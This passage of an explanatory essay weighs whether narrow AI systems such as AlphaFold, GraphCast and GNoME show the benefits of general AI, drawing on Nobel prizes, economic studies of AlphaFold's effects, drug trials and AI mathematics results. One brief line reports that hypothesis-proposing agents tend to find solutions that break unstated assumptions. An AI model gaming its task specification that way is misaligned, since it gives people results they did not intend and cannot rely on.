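The developers argue from the success of systems like AlphaFold that much broader systems may bring benefits too. Their argument is strongest for training methods, which have moved from narrow systems to general ones. Kohli describes how AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, combined a language model with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero, a system that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind then used some of the findings from AlphaProof in the version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

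AlphaProof also shows that a general model can help make a problem suitable for narrow AI. Its designers had too few problems written in the formal language that lets a computer check a proof, so they had Gemini translate ordinary mathematical problems into that language to build a large training library. This is a small example of what Hassabis hopes general AI will do for science.

But board games and formal proofs both have clear scores. The transfer is good evidence that the methods work across many problems with clear scores, and weak evidence about problems without them. Some of AlphaFold's design is also specific to its task. Its triangle updates are based on a fact about distances in space that has no obvious use in reading medical records.

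Computing power, engineering skill and confidence carry over too. Confidence helps start projects, as it did with AlphaFold after AlphaGo's victory, but it isn't separate evidence that they will work.

Researchers chose the question AlphaFold was built to answer, and there is no reason to think that skill at answering questions brings skill at choosing them. Khosrowi (2025), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, distinguishes using machine learning to carry out research from using it to set the research agenda, and argues that philosophers have neglected the shift from the first to the second. AlphaFold is an example of only the first use. Kohli reports that newer agents, which can propose hypotheses, make it more important for scientists to specify problems very precisely, because the agents otherwise tend to find solutions that break unstated assumptions.

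Forming new concepts may be harder still. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, argues that current AI excels at prediction within an existing framework but is not set up to replace the framework. His example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. Farr found that death rates were higher in low-lying districts, and he blamed bad air, which he thought collected there. In fact, these districts were closer to the polluted Thames. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak very well, but it would not have come up with the idea of a microorganism in the water.

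The example is less damaging to AI than it looks, because Farr had the same records and reached the wrong conclusion himself. Biologists needed microscopes and laboratory cultures, so the case is partly about missing data. Another of Djajadikerta's examples avoids this problem. Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict planetary orbits accurately. But it did so using a patchwork of statistical regularities, without forming any representation of gravity. The data were sufficient to infer gravity, but accurate predictions did not require it.

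Djajadikerta also explains why the methods that worked for chess may not produce new theories. Chess has a simple rule for who has won, so a program can improve by playing itself. Science has no such rule for choosing between theories. Lorentz's theory of light and Einstein's special relativity initially explained the known data about equally well, and Einstein's proved better only because it led to so much more. A program could be designed to favor simple theories. One that was, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations in a test set taken from physics lectures, while earlier software had recovered 71. But people had chosen the variables for it, and all the equations were already known. Simplicity can also mislead, since the "plum pudding" model of the atom was simple and wrong.

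Many valuable discoveries need no new framework. AlphaFold works entirely within existing biology, and it still won its makers a Nobel Prize. If most of the remaining benefits are like that, systems that only predict could deliver them, and Djajadikerta's argument would not be a serious problem for people who prefer tools. If many of them need new concepts, tools like AlphaFold will not be enough, as Hassabis says, but general AI may not be enough either. Djajadikerta sees no guarantee that much stronger general reasoning would lead to such discoveries by default. He points to the internet, which made knowledge far easier to search but did not accelerate science as much as some people expected, mostly because of deeper problems in how science is organised, such as career incentives.

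## The 2024 Nobel Prizes and who can claim AlphaFold

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics for the foundations of modern AI and half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Developers of general AI and their critics have both used these awards since. The developers present AlphaFold as proof that their plan works, and critics can point out that the AI system recognised with a Nobel Prize is a narrow one.

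### What the committees honoured

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). Hopfield invented a network that stores patterns such as images. In its simplest form, each node *i* has a value *s*<sub>i</sub> of +1 or −1, and a weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> sets how strongly nodes *i* and *j* influence each other. The network as a whole has an energy, which physicists would recognise from the theory of magnets:

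*E* = −½ Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub>

Training sets the weights so that the stored images have low energy. When the network receives a damaged image, it updates its nodes one at a time, lowering *E* until it reaches the stored image most like the damaged one. Hinton built on this with the Boltzmann machine, which learns the characteristic features of a set of examples and can then classify images or create new ones. AlphaFold and today's language models are both neural networks, so the physics prize honours work that underlies both narrow and general-purpose AI.

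Half of the chemistry prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*, 2024). In 2003 Baker had designed a protein unlike any that existed. Neither prize was for general AI, and neither announcement mentions it.

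The Scientific American opinion article *Don’t Panic. AI Isn’t Coming to End Scientific Exploration* takes an equally narrow view of the awards, arguing that the physics prize rewarded research on the physical principles of information, not AI in general. It compares AlphaFold to blue light-emitting diodes and lithium-ion batteries, two other Nobel-winning inventions that became ordinary tools.

### How each side has used them

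Hassabis still presents AlphaFold as part of DeepMind's larger plan. In a talk reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* in March 2025, he repeated the two-step mission. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he called AlphaFold "the proof point that this could be possible", where "this" means using AI to improve human health. He also described AlphaGo, AlphaFold and now Gemini as intermediate goals on the way to something as ambitious as AGI.

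A prize for one of the early stages can't show that DeepMind's route leads to AGI or that AGI would be more useful.

Hassabis has also provided some of the critics' strongest evidence. In *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, an April 2026 interview by Huge Conversations, he described AlphaFold as narrow AI that serves only one purpose, and said that people "don't have to wait until AGI arrives" to start benefiting from AI. But, as at Stanford, he expected such tools to draw on AGI research.

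His interviewer, Cleo Abram, reminded him of a remark he had made to the Guardian in 2025. He had said that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and researchers would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* presented the remark as a confession. The title calls him the Nobel laureate of AI, although he won his prize in chemistry for a single tool.

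Jumper makes smaller claims for AlphaFold. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), he said it predicts the result of one kind of experiment and is not a model of the whole cell. He added that it produces science worthy of the journal *Nature* at the press of a button, but "in a very narrow category". Ullah, a technology writer, attributes a stronger view to him, that people should judge AI by what it delivers and that highly useful AI will come even if AGI never does. Ullah does not say where Jumper expressed this view, so the attribution is weak evidence of what Jumper thinks. Chemistry World's *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science* quotes him directly, soon after the award, as hoping that AlphaFold would be "just one of many" AI systems that mattered deeply to biology, a hope both camps could share.

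Jumper's career is just as hard to use as evidence for one side. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, which builds general-purpose models. Roy, Love and Metz report in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* that he had already been a key member of Google's team for AI coding. *AlphaFold creator and Nobel Prize winner John Jumper joins Anthropic*, a commentary on the lifestyle website Indulgexpress, treated the move as a loss. It argued that AlphaFold at least had a clear scientific purpose, whereas the ever-larger general models consume huge amounts of energy to produce marketing copy. Someone who expects general AI to transform science could equally say that Jumper, who helped create the best narrow system, has chosen to work on broader ones. But people change jobs for many reasons, and he may well build more specialized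 systems at Anthropic.

Hinton has used his prize to argue for caution. When he won, he told the Associated Press that "Neural networks are the future", but at the Nobel banquet that December he warned that people might be unable to control digital beings more intelligent than themselves. The prize gave him a larger audience, but the committee had judged his work on how networks learn, not his forecasts. His prize is therefore no more evidence for his warning than the chemistry prize is for the benefits of AGI.

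### What the pursuit of general AI contributed

The argument over credit rests on the factual question of whether AlphaFold would exist if nobody had been trying to build general AI. DeepMind certainly would not have existed in the same form. Its founders wanted to build AGI, and Hassabis told Fortune that he sold the company to Google mostly because Google's computing power would bring AGI closer. He also credits Google with giving his researchers the resources and time to work on deep scientific problems.

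Computing power helped, though AlphaFold needed far less of it than a large language model. Hassabis recalled in the Huge Conversations interview that he worked out on his phone, during a meeting, that DeepMind could predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins within a year. He assumed ten seconds for each. One computer would have needed

200,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 63 years

so a little over 60 computers could have done the job in a year. Jumper gives five to ten minutes as the time for a single prediction, and at five minutes the job would have taken about 1,900 computers. A university might have managed the lower figure, but the higher one would have been easy only for a company like Google.

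Designing the network took more than computing power. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 points higher than AlphaFold 1 on the 100-point accuracy scale used in the protein-prediction contest. His team then removed features one at a time to see which had mattered. The score fell only 2 to 2.5 points without the technique many outsiders credited, which builds the symmetries of three-dimensional space into the network. Almost all the other single removals also had little effect. Removing two features together lowered the score by perhaps 12 to 15 points, because the team had solved most problems in two ways and each solution could compensate for the loss of the other.

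AlphaFold 2 was the sum of many medium-sized improvements. By Jumper's estimate, even a very productive machine learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten, so the team must have run many failed experiments. Such work favours an organisation that can keep specialists on one problem for years, whether or not it is trying to build AGI. This is difficult for a university group because its students need to finish their theses.

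In the same interview, Jumper explains how much AlphaFold 2's design mattered. AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 learned from the same protein structures. An academic laboratory later retrained AlphaFold 2 on only 1% of the Protein Data Bank, and Jumper says it was still more accurate than AlphaFold 1. He concludes that the new ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data. This is a strong reply to the claim that DeepMind merely collected the reward for other people's measurements, although beating AlphaFold 1 is much easier than matching AlphaFold 2.

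### How much came from games and language

The history of AlphaFold's methods is less favourable to DeepMind's account. Hassabis stresses the resemblance between folding a protein and playing Go. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports Jumper saying that early attempts to borrow methods from AlphaGo went in the wrong direction. These attempts used reinforcement learning and tried to minimise a protein's energy. The approach that worked was supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. According to the summary, part of the project began during a hackathon, a week set aside for experimental projects, when a small group at DeepMind searched Google for "grand challenges in biology" and found protein folding on the list.

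Other methods did carry over to AlphaFold. AlphaFold 1 relied on an image-recognition network that someone else had designed. AlphaFold 2 makes heavy use of attention, a technique by which a network learns which parts of its input should influence one another. Attention is also central to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text and which modern language models are built on. Translation was then a specialized task that researchers could work on without pursuing AGI.

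Jumper's team also had to adapt what it borrowed. At one stage the network combined attention with convolutions, the standard component of image recognition, and removing the convolutions made it more accurate. Jumper calls AlphaFold 2 "the opposite" of the bitter lesson as people usually apply it, because its designers built so much specialist knowledge into the network.

The plasma controller is better evidence that methods developed for games can work in science. DeepMind trained it with reinforcement learning, which the company had developed for Atari and Go. But the Swiss Plasma Center supplied the simulator and the tokamak, neither of which came from AI research.

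### What others had already built

All the experimental structures behind AlphaFold came from the public Protein Data Bank. The prediction contest gave DeepMind a reason to choose the problem and a way to measure success. In *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Randolph quotes John Moult, the contest's co-founder, as saying that DeepMind wanted a problem on which it could clearly show itself and the world whether it had succeeded.

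Universities also trained the people who built AlphaFold. The University of Chicago's *How an ‘accidental chemist’ honed his approach at UChicago* describes Jumper's doctoral thesis, for which he wrote a program that used machine learning to simulate how proteins fold. He finished in 2017 and joined DeepMind a few months later. Hassabis put him in charge of AlphaFold six months after his doctorate, a risk that a more traditional institution would probably not have taken.

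Baker's laboratory, a university group with support from a medical charity, is the closest thing to a comparison. It was designing proteins long before DeepMind existed. In July 2021, about eight months after AlphaFold 2 won the contest, the laboratory published RoseTTAFold, a structure-prediction program that was almost as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Baker's team had done the work before DeepMind released its code.

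RoseTTAFold shows that an academic laboratory could build such a system, but not that one would have done so first. Baker's team had heard DeepMind outline its approach and borrowed some of the ideas, and knowing that a problem can be solved makes it easier to commit months to it.

### Years gained

The pursuit of general AI deserves credit only for the time it saved if someone else would eventually have built an equivalent of AlphaFold. If accurate predictions bring a benefit *b* each year, and the pursuit of general AI brought them forward by *k* years, its contribution was roughly

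*b* × *k*

and not the whole benefit of AlphaFold for ever. The 10 or 20 years that most people had expected to wait suggest a large *k*. RoseTTAFold's quick arrival suggests that the academic field was closer than it knew, though DeepMind's example must account for some of that speed. A gain of several years seems more likely than either a few months or two decades, but nobody can rerun the history to check.

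Giving millions of researchers access several years earlier would be a real achievement for a company that set out to build AGI, but it would be a benefit of *trying* to build AGI. DeepMind produced AlphaFold without having AGI, so the history cannot show what AGI itself would add. It does support Hassabis's idea that a slow, careful AGI programme could produce specialized tools along the way. It is also a fair objection to critics who would stop all such research and expect the tools to keep coming at the same rate.

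An AGI programme also does not reliably keep producing such tools. In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Some members had left, and others had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs. Randolph reports that scientists were not alarmed, partly because researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of the work. Moult was not surprised, since DeepMind had done what it set out to do. But he listed problems that nobody has fully solved, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them.

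### What a Nobel Prize can be evidence of

The chemistry prize is good evidence that protein structure prediction matters and that AlphaFold did it well. Expert judges with no stake in the AI debate reached that conclusion only four years after the result. Their decision counts against dismissing AI's contribution to science as publicity.

The prize for AlphaFold is poor evidence about general AI in either direction. No general AI existed in 2020, so any AI system honoured for work done by then had to be less than general. The most honoured AI would therefore have been narrow, as critics observe, whether general AI turns out to be enormously useful or nearly useless for science. A prize committee also looks only at successes. It does not report how many specialized systems failed on other problems, and readers would need to know that to judge how far the specialized approach can go.

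No more than three people can share a Nobel science prize, so it could never have recognised the crystallographers, the contest's organisers or the rest of DeepMind's team. The list of winners is therefore also a bad guide to which of these contributions AlphaFold depended on.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also supported its decision by noting that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold by October 2024. That shows scientists found the predictions worth having, but it does not show how much faster their research went.

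## Measured benefits of specialized systems

Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind has put the number of AlphaFold users at 3.5 million, according to Mint. The critics' case depends less on the number of users than on what they achieve that they would not have achieved without the tool. Economists and data scientists have begun to measure this for AlphaFold, and some other specialized systems now have track records too.

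### Laboratory work after AlphaFold

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) tested whether AlphaFold was replacing laboratory work. They studied 61,638 protein structures that researchers solved by experiment and deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits did not fall after July 2021, when DeepMind published its first 365,000 predictions, and it may have risen slightly. Researchers were not just finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. They also did not turn to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since its average confidence in the proteins they chose fell by only one point out of 100.

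Habit may explain some of this, since many structural biologists have tenure and prefer the work they trained for. But the predictions also have shortcomings. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to give a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer often needs the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached.

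AlphaFold did change how the experiments are done. In X-ray crystallography, a researcher grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and works back from the scattered rays to the structure. The easiest way to do the last step, called molecular replacement, starts from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used it for just under half of the proteins that had no known relative in the archive. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points, because a prediction could serve as the starting model. By early 2024, more than half of the starting models for proteins without a close relative came from AlphaFold, against about 10% for proteins with one. (These shares cover structures solved by molecular replacement whose authors named a starting model.)

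Electron microscopists use the predictions too. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) found about 850 archive entries up to January 2023 that came with a paper using AlphaFold. More than 60% of these entries were from electron microscopy.

Molecular replacement is faster than the alternatives, so these researchers probably saved time. Hill and Stein count how often the researchers used it but don't measure how many hours it saved. It also speeds up only the last step, and researchers still have to grow the crystal first.

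A second large study found a much bigger effect on experiments. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Google DeepMind funded the study, although Innovation Growth Lab states in *Impacts of AI in Science* that it kept full control of the methods and the report.

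The two results can both be true. If AlphaFold's adopters had been producing a tenth of all structures, a 45% increase in their output would raise the total by only 4.5%, which would be hard to detect. But the adopters may also have been more productive to begin with. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers to reduce this problem, but say they cannot rule it out. Google DeepMind (2025) was less careful when it wrote that users "see an increase of over 40%", which suggests the tool caused the increase.

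### A shift towards neglected proteins

The best evidence that AlphaFold changed science beyond structural biology comes from a natural experiment. Of about 570,000 well-documented proteins in a curated database, only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. For those proteins a prediction added little, but for the rest it was new information. Hill and Stein therefore compared how research on the two groups changed, leaving out papers about structure itself. If *U* is the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins and *S* the number on solved ones, they estimated

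(*U*<sub>after</sub> / *U*<sub>before</sub>) / (*S*<sub>after</sub> / *S*<sub>before</sub>) − 1

The figure was 16% to 25%, depending on how papers that discuss several proteins are counted, and 35% to 40% by 2024. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the release, which makes the comparison more credible.

This figure measures a shift in research toward unsolved proteins, not necessarily an increase in total research. If papers on unsolved proteins rose by 10% while papers on solved ones fell by 10%, the formula would give 1.1 / 0.9 − 1 ≈ 22%, although the total might not have grown. A shift into neglected areas can still be valuable, and it runs against the general tendency Hao and colleagues found for AI to concentrate research on topics with plenty of data.

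Citations leave some doubt about whether AlphaFold caused the shift toward previously unsolved proteins. Papers on these proteins cite the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, as one would expect if it did. But in 2024 only about 2% of all protein papers cited them. If a 35% rise in work on unsolved proteins consisted entirely of extra papers, those would make up about a quarter of that work, and papers citing AlphaFold account for only a small part of that quarter. Hill and Stein suspect that many scientists use the predictions without citing them. That is plausible for a free database, but how much of the rise can be attributed to AlphaFold depends heavily on whether they are right.

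A second test compared proteins just long enough to get a prediction with those just too short, since DeepMind did not publish predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids. Research on the longer proteins grew much faster. The plausible range for 2024 runs from a doubling to a two-hundredfold increase, so the test supports the direction of the effect but barely constrains its size.

### Citations, patents and clinical work

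Ampudia Vicente and Richardson followed AlphaFold's influence further, through some 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Their estimates compare work that builds on AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology:

| Outcome | Papers | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | Not applicable | 2.5% more | 5.1% more (marginal evidence) |
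| Citations | 28.9% more | 8% more | 10.4% more |
| Work related to disease | No increase | 9.3% more likely | 5.0% more likely |
| Citation in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear increase | No clear increase |

Patents were also 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to cite the work.

The publication figures are small for a tool that can replace months of measurement. The clinical result is the most likely to mislead. Papers that build on AlphaFold are about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers who write them have no clear advantage over their colleagues in clinical citations. Perhaps scientists use AlphaFold mostly in projects that were already close to medicine. Clinical citations are also rare, so a real effect on researchers could be too small to detect. By March 2025, the study had linked 267 clinical publications directly to AlphaFold, compared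 with nearly 41,000 papers of all kinds.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also compared AlphaFold with other leading methods of the same period, some of which used no AI. AlphaFold did about as well as the others on patents and publication counts. It did better on experimental structures, and its influence was still growing after theirs had levelled off. On this evidence, AlphaFold is an unusually successful scientific method, but its measured effects are of the same order as those of other good methods.

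Who benefits is less certain. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of papers in top journals. This fits Aguirre's description of tools that strengthen scientists everywhere. However, Hill and Stein cite work by Yu, who found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold and that the citation gap between them and their colleagues widened.

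### From structures to drugs

The shift towards neglected proteins had not reached drug discovery by 2024. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether a small molecule binds to a given protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug, and found no significant move towards proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. Many potential targets remained. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein's preferred explanation is that companies need more than a structure. Before a company spends money on a protein, somebody has to show what the protein does in a disease, and nobody has done this for most neglected proteins.

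Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis set up to turn AlphaFold's methods into medicines, is the most direct test of whether patients will benefit. The company claims that its current software is more than twice as accurate as its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, on the hardest cases of a drug molecule binding to a protein, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Nobody outside the company has replicated that result. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that the company has 17 candidate molecules under development.

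None of Isomorphic Labs' drug candidates had entered human trials by late November 2026, though in January Hassabis had expected the first trials to begin by the end of the year. When the company announced $5 billion of new investment on 17 November, it reported positive results from preclinical work, which comes before any testing on people, and said trials were still ahead (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The investment shows that some well-informed people expect the approach to work, but it is not evidence of a medical benefit.

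Other companies are further along. The Business Times' *AI for life science*, an opinion piece for investors, counts about 175 drug programmes that began with AI and have entered human trials, and no approvals by the US regulator, the FDA. It reports that AI-discovered molecules pass the first phase of trials 80% to 90% of the time, against about 52% for conventional ones, and the second phase about 40% of the time, against 29% to 40%. Taking the middle of each range, the share that reaches the final phase is

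AI-discovered: 0.85 × 0.40 = 34%

conventional: 0.52 × 0.345 ≈ 18%

Most of the advantage comes from the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way* gives the historical success rate in early trials as 40% to 65%, and the advantage is much smaller when measured against the top of that range. In the second phase, which is the first test of whether a drug works, AI-discovered molecules have done only slightly better, if at all.

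Two of the most advanced drugs were developed with little or no help from AlphaFold. Insilico Medicine started work on rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, in 2019, the year before AlphaFold 2 won its contest. One AI found the target protein, another suggested molecules, and chemists made and tested them. The company says it reached a candidate in 18 months instead of the usual four and a half years. The drug has since done well in a mid-stage trial.

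Zasocitinib is a psoriasis pill that BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes as designed with AI. In that trial, it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. The pill's design relied on software from Schrödinger that combines machine learning with simulations of molecular physics. FDA approval would be good evidence for specialized computing in drug design, though Schrödinger's chief executive says the company wasn't calling its methods AI.

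No approved drug can yet be credited to AlphaFold or its successors, but this is only weak evidence against them. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, and AlphaFold 2 has been public for about five, so even an extremely useful tool probably wouldn't have led to an approved drug yet. Counts of "AI drugs" also leave out ordinary projects in which a chemist looked up a predicted structure and saved a few months.

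A more serious worry is that better design does not address the main cause of failure. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* cites Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, on this point. AI is getting better at designing drugs to fit their targets, but most drugs that fail in trials already fit their targets well and fail because the target was the wrong one. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor, counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to add to the crowding. Rentosertib is a partial counterexample, because AI identified its target as well as designing the drug.

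Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, runs the drug company Novartis, which works with Isomorphic. He thinks that within a decade AI could cut the average drug's development time from 12 years to about 8, and he hopes it will raise the share of drugs entering trials that win approval from 8% to 12%. The same number of drugs entering trials would then produce 50% more approved drugs, about four years sooner. Mostly specialized tools would then have benefited patients greatly, but the gain would still be far short of Amodei's tenfold acceleration.

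### The GNoME crystals

In materials science, critics have questioned whether DeepMind's best-known result was a benefit at all. In November 2023 the company announced that GNoME, a neural network that predicts the energy of crystals, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were stable. Stability has an exact meaning here. A crystal is stable if it cannot lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds, so that

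*E*(crystal) ≤ Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> *E*(*i*)

for every mixture of known compounds *i*, in proportions *x*<sub>i</sub>, that contains the same atoms. GNoME proposed candidates, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation checked their energies, and the results went back into its training.

A stable crystal may still be useless or impossible to make in practice. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list critically in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes practical use very unlikely. They also objected to the word "materials", since nobody had shown that the compounds could do anything. They still expected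 the list to include some valuable compounds.

DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other laboratories had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, according to the paper). Those crystals are good evidence that the predictions are physically sound, but the experimenters made them independently, so they are not evidence that GNoME sped anything up. The chemists' complaint was mostly about usefulness, which DeepMind's reply does not address. The dispute is partly about what to count. As a list of candidates for further screening, 380,000 crystals could be valuable even if nearly all are worthless, as long as chemists have an easy way to find the few that aren't.

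### Plasma control on other machines

After the 2022 experiment in Lausanne, DeepMind and the Swiss team reported in 2023 that they had made the controller's plasma shapes up to 65% more accurate and cut the training time for a new task to a third or less. Imprecise shapes and long training had been two of the main practical objections to the method.

A group led from Princeton then applied reinforcement learning to a different problem on a larger machine, the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. A fusion plasma produces more energy at high pressure, but high pressure also makes tearing instabilities more likely, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect and the plasma can escape. The group first trained a network to use the machine's measurements to estimate the chance of a tear up to 300 milliseconds ahead. They then trained a controller to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's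 shape to keep the pressure high and the chance of a tear below a set limit. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the controller did this in real time in experiments.

This shows that the approach works on more than one machine and for more than one task, though each needed its own training. In October 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC that is meant to release more energy than its plasma absorbs. DeepMind's work includes a fast plasma simulator and a search for efficient ways to run the machine. SPARC was still under construction then, so the partnership was only a plan. The gains measured in fusion so far are in accuracy, training time and stability during experiments, not in electricity production.

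### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a specialized system improving an everyday service. Conventional forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics for each cell, one short time step after another. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, instead learned from 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier to predict the state six hours from now, then repeats the process with its own output to forecast further ahead.

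GraphCast's developers compared it with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which was widely regarded as the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip.

The forecasting centres soon built their own versions. The European Centre put its AI system into regular operation in February 2025 and reported that it was up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures and used about a thousand times less energy per forecast. In July, the centre added a version that makes many forecasts at once to show how uncertain they are. The US weather agency NOAA introduced AI models based on GraphCast that December. The first of these predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than NOAA's physics-based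 model, but was worse at predicting their intensity.

Both centres kept their physics-based models running. The AI systems still depend on them, because each forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which the centres produce by combining observations with a physics model. The historical records used for training were produced the same way. GraphCast therefore relied on decades of earlier public work, as AlphaFold did on the Protein Data Bank.

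Unlike a new drug candidate, a better weather forecast needs no factory or clinical trial before people can use it, and forecasters can check it against the weather within days. That is why an improvement in one step of forecasting reached the public within about two years of GraphCast's publication. Forecasting centres have measured the gains in accuracy and computing use. The number of lives or harvests saved also depends on whether warnings reach people who can act on them.

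## Mathematics and theory done by general-purpose models

Developers of general AI have their best evidence of its benefits in mathematics. During 2026, general-purpose models solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and no specialized mathematics program had done as much. Mathematicians can check some proofs even faster than forecasters can check a weather prediction, because software can verify each step.

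Specialized programs had already made some progress in mathematics. In October 2024 Meta announced an AI that looks for Lyapunov functions, formulas which show that a moving system such as a pendulum will stay stable. It found one for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms, but Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that people had to give it a lot of help. AlphaProof, another specialized program, achieved medal-standard results, but on problems written for school students.

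### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI companies now test their models on them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved 10 of the problems and made progress on 11 others, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard list of Erdős problems, pointed this out within days, and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts. A problem can stay on such a list just because its keeper has never seen the paper that solves it. Finding that paper is useful, and a model trained on a very wide range of text is well suited to it, but it isn't a mathematical discovery.

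Original solutions soon followed. In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with no human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the model used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. OpenAI tried all ten, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. So an AI company can't always check a proof easily, unless someone also writes it in a language that a computer can check.

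In May an unreleased OpenAI model did something much bigger. Place *n* points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count, *u*(*n*), grows only slightly faster than *n* itself, so that for every *ε* > 0

*u*(*n*) < *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup>

once *n* is large enough. The model disproved this, which means that for some fixed *ε* there are arrangements of more and more points that break the limit. Bloom, who had exposed the mistake of the previous October, put his name to a paper verifying the result. A disproof of this kind needs only one family of examples, whereas a proof would have had to cover every possible arrangement.

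The problem is in combinatorial geometry, but the construction uses class field towers, which come from number theory. TensorFeed, an AI news site, argues that nothing would have led a program trained on either field alone to connect them. This argument for breadth is untested, because nobody has tried to build such a program. Still, Hassabis has long said that general systems would make discoveries by joining distant fields, and this is an example of one doing so.

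In August OpenAI released ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes the company in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* as saying the computation needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000. People then used the same model to write up the arguments. The price is low, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten results as a selection, so they don't show how often the model fails.

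### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

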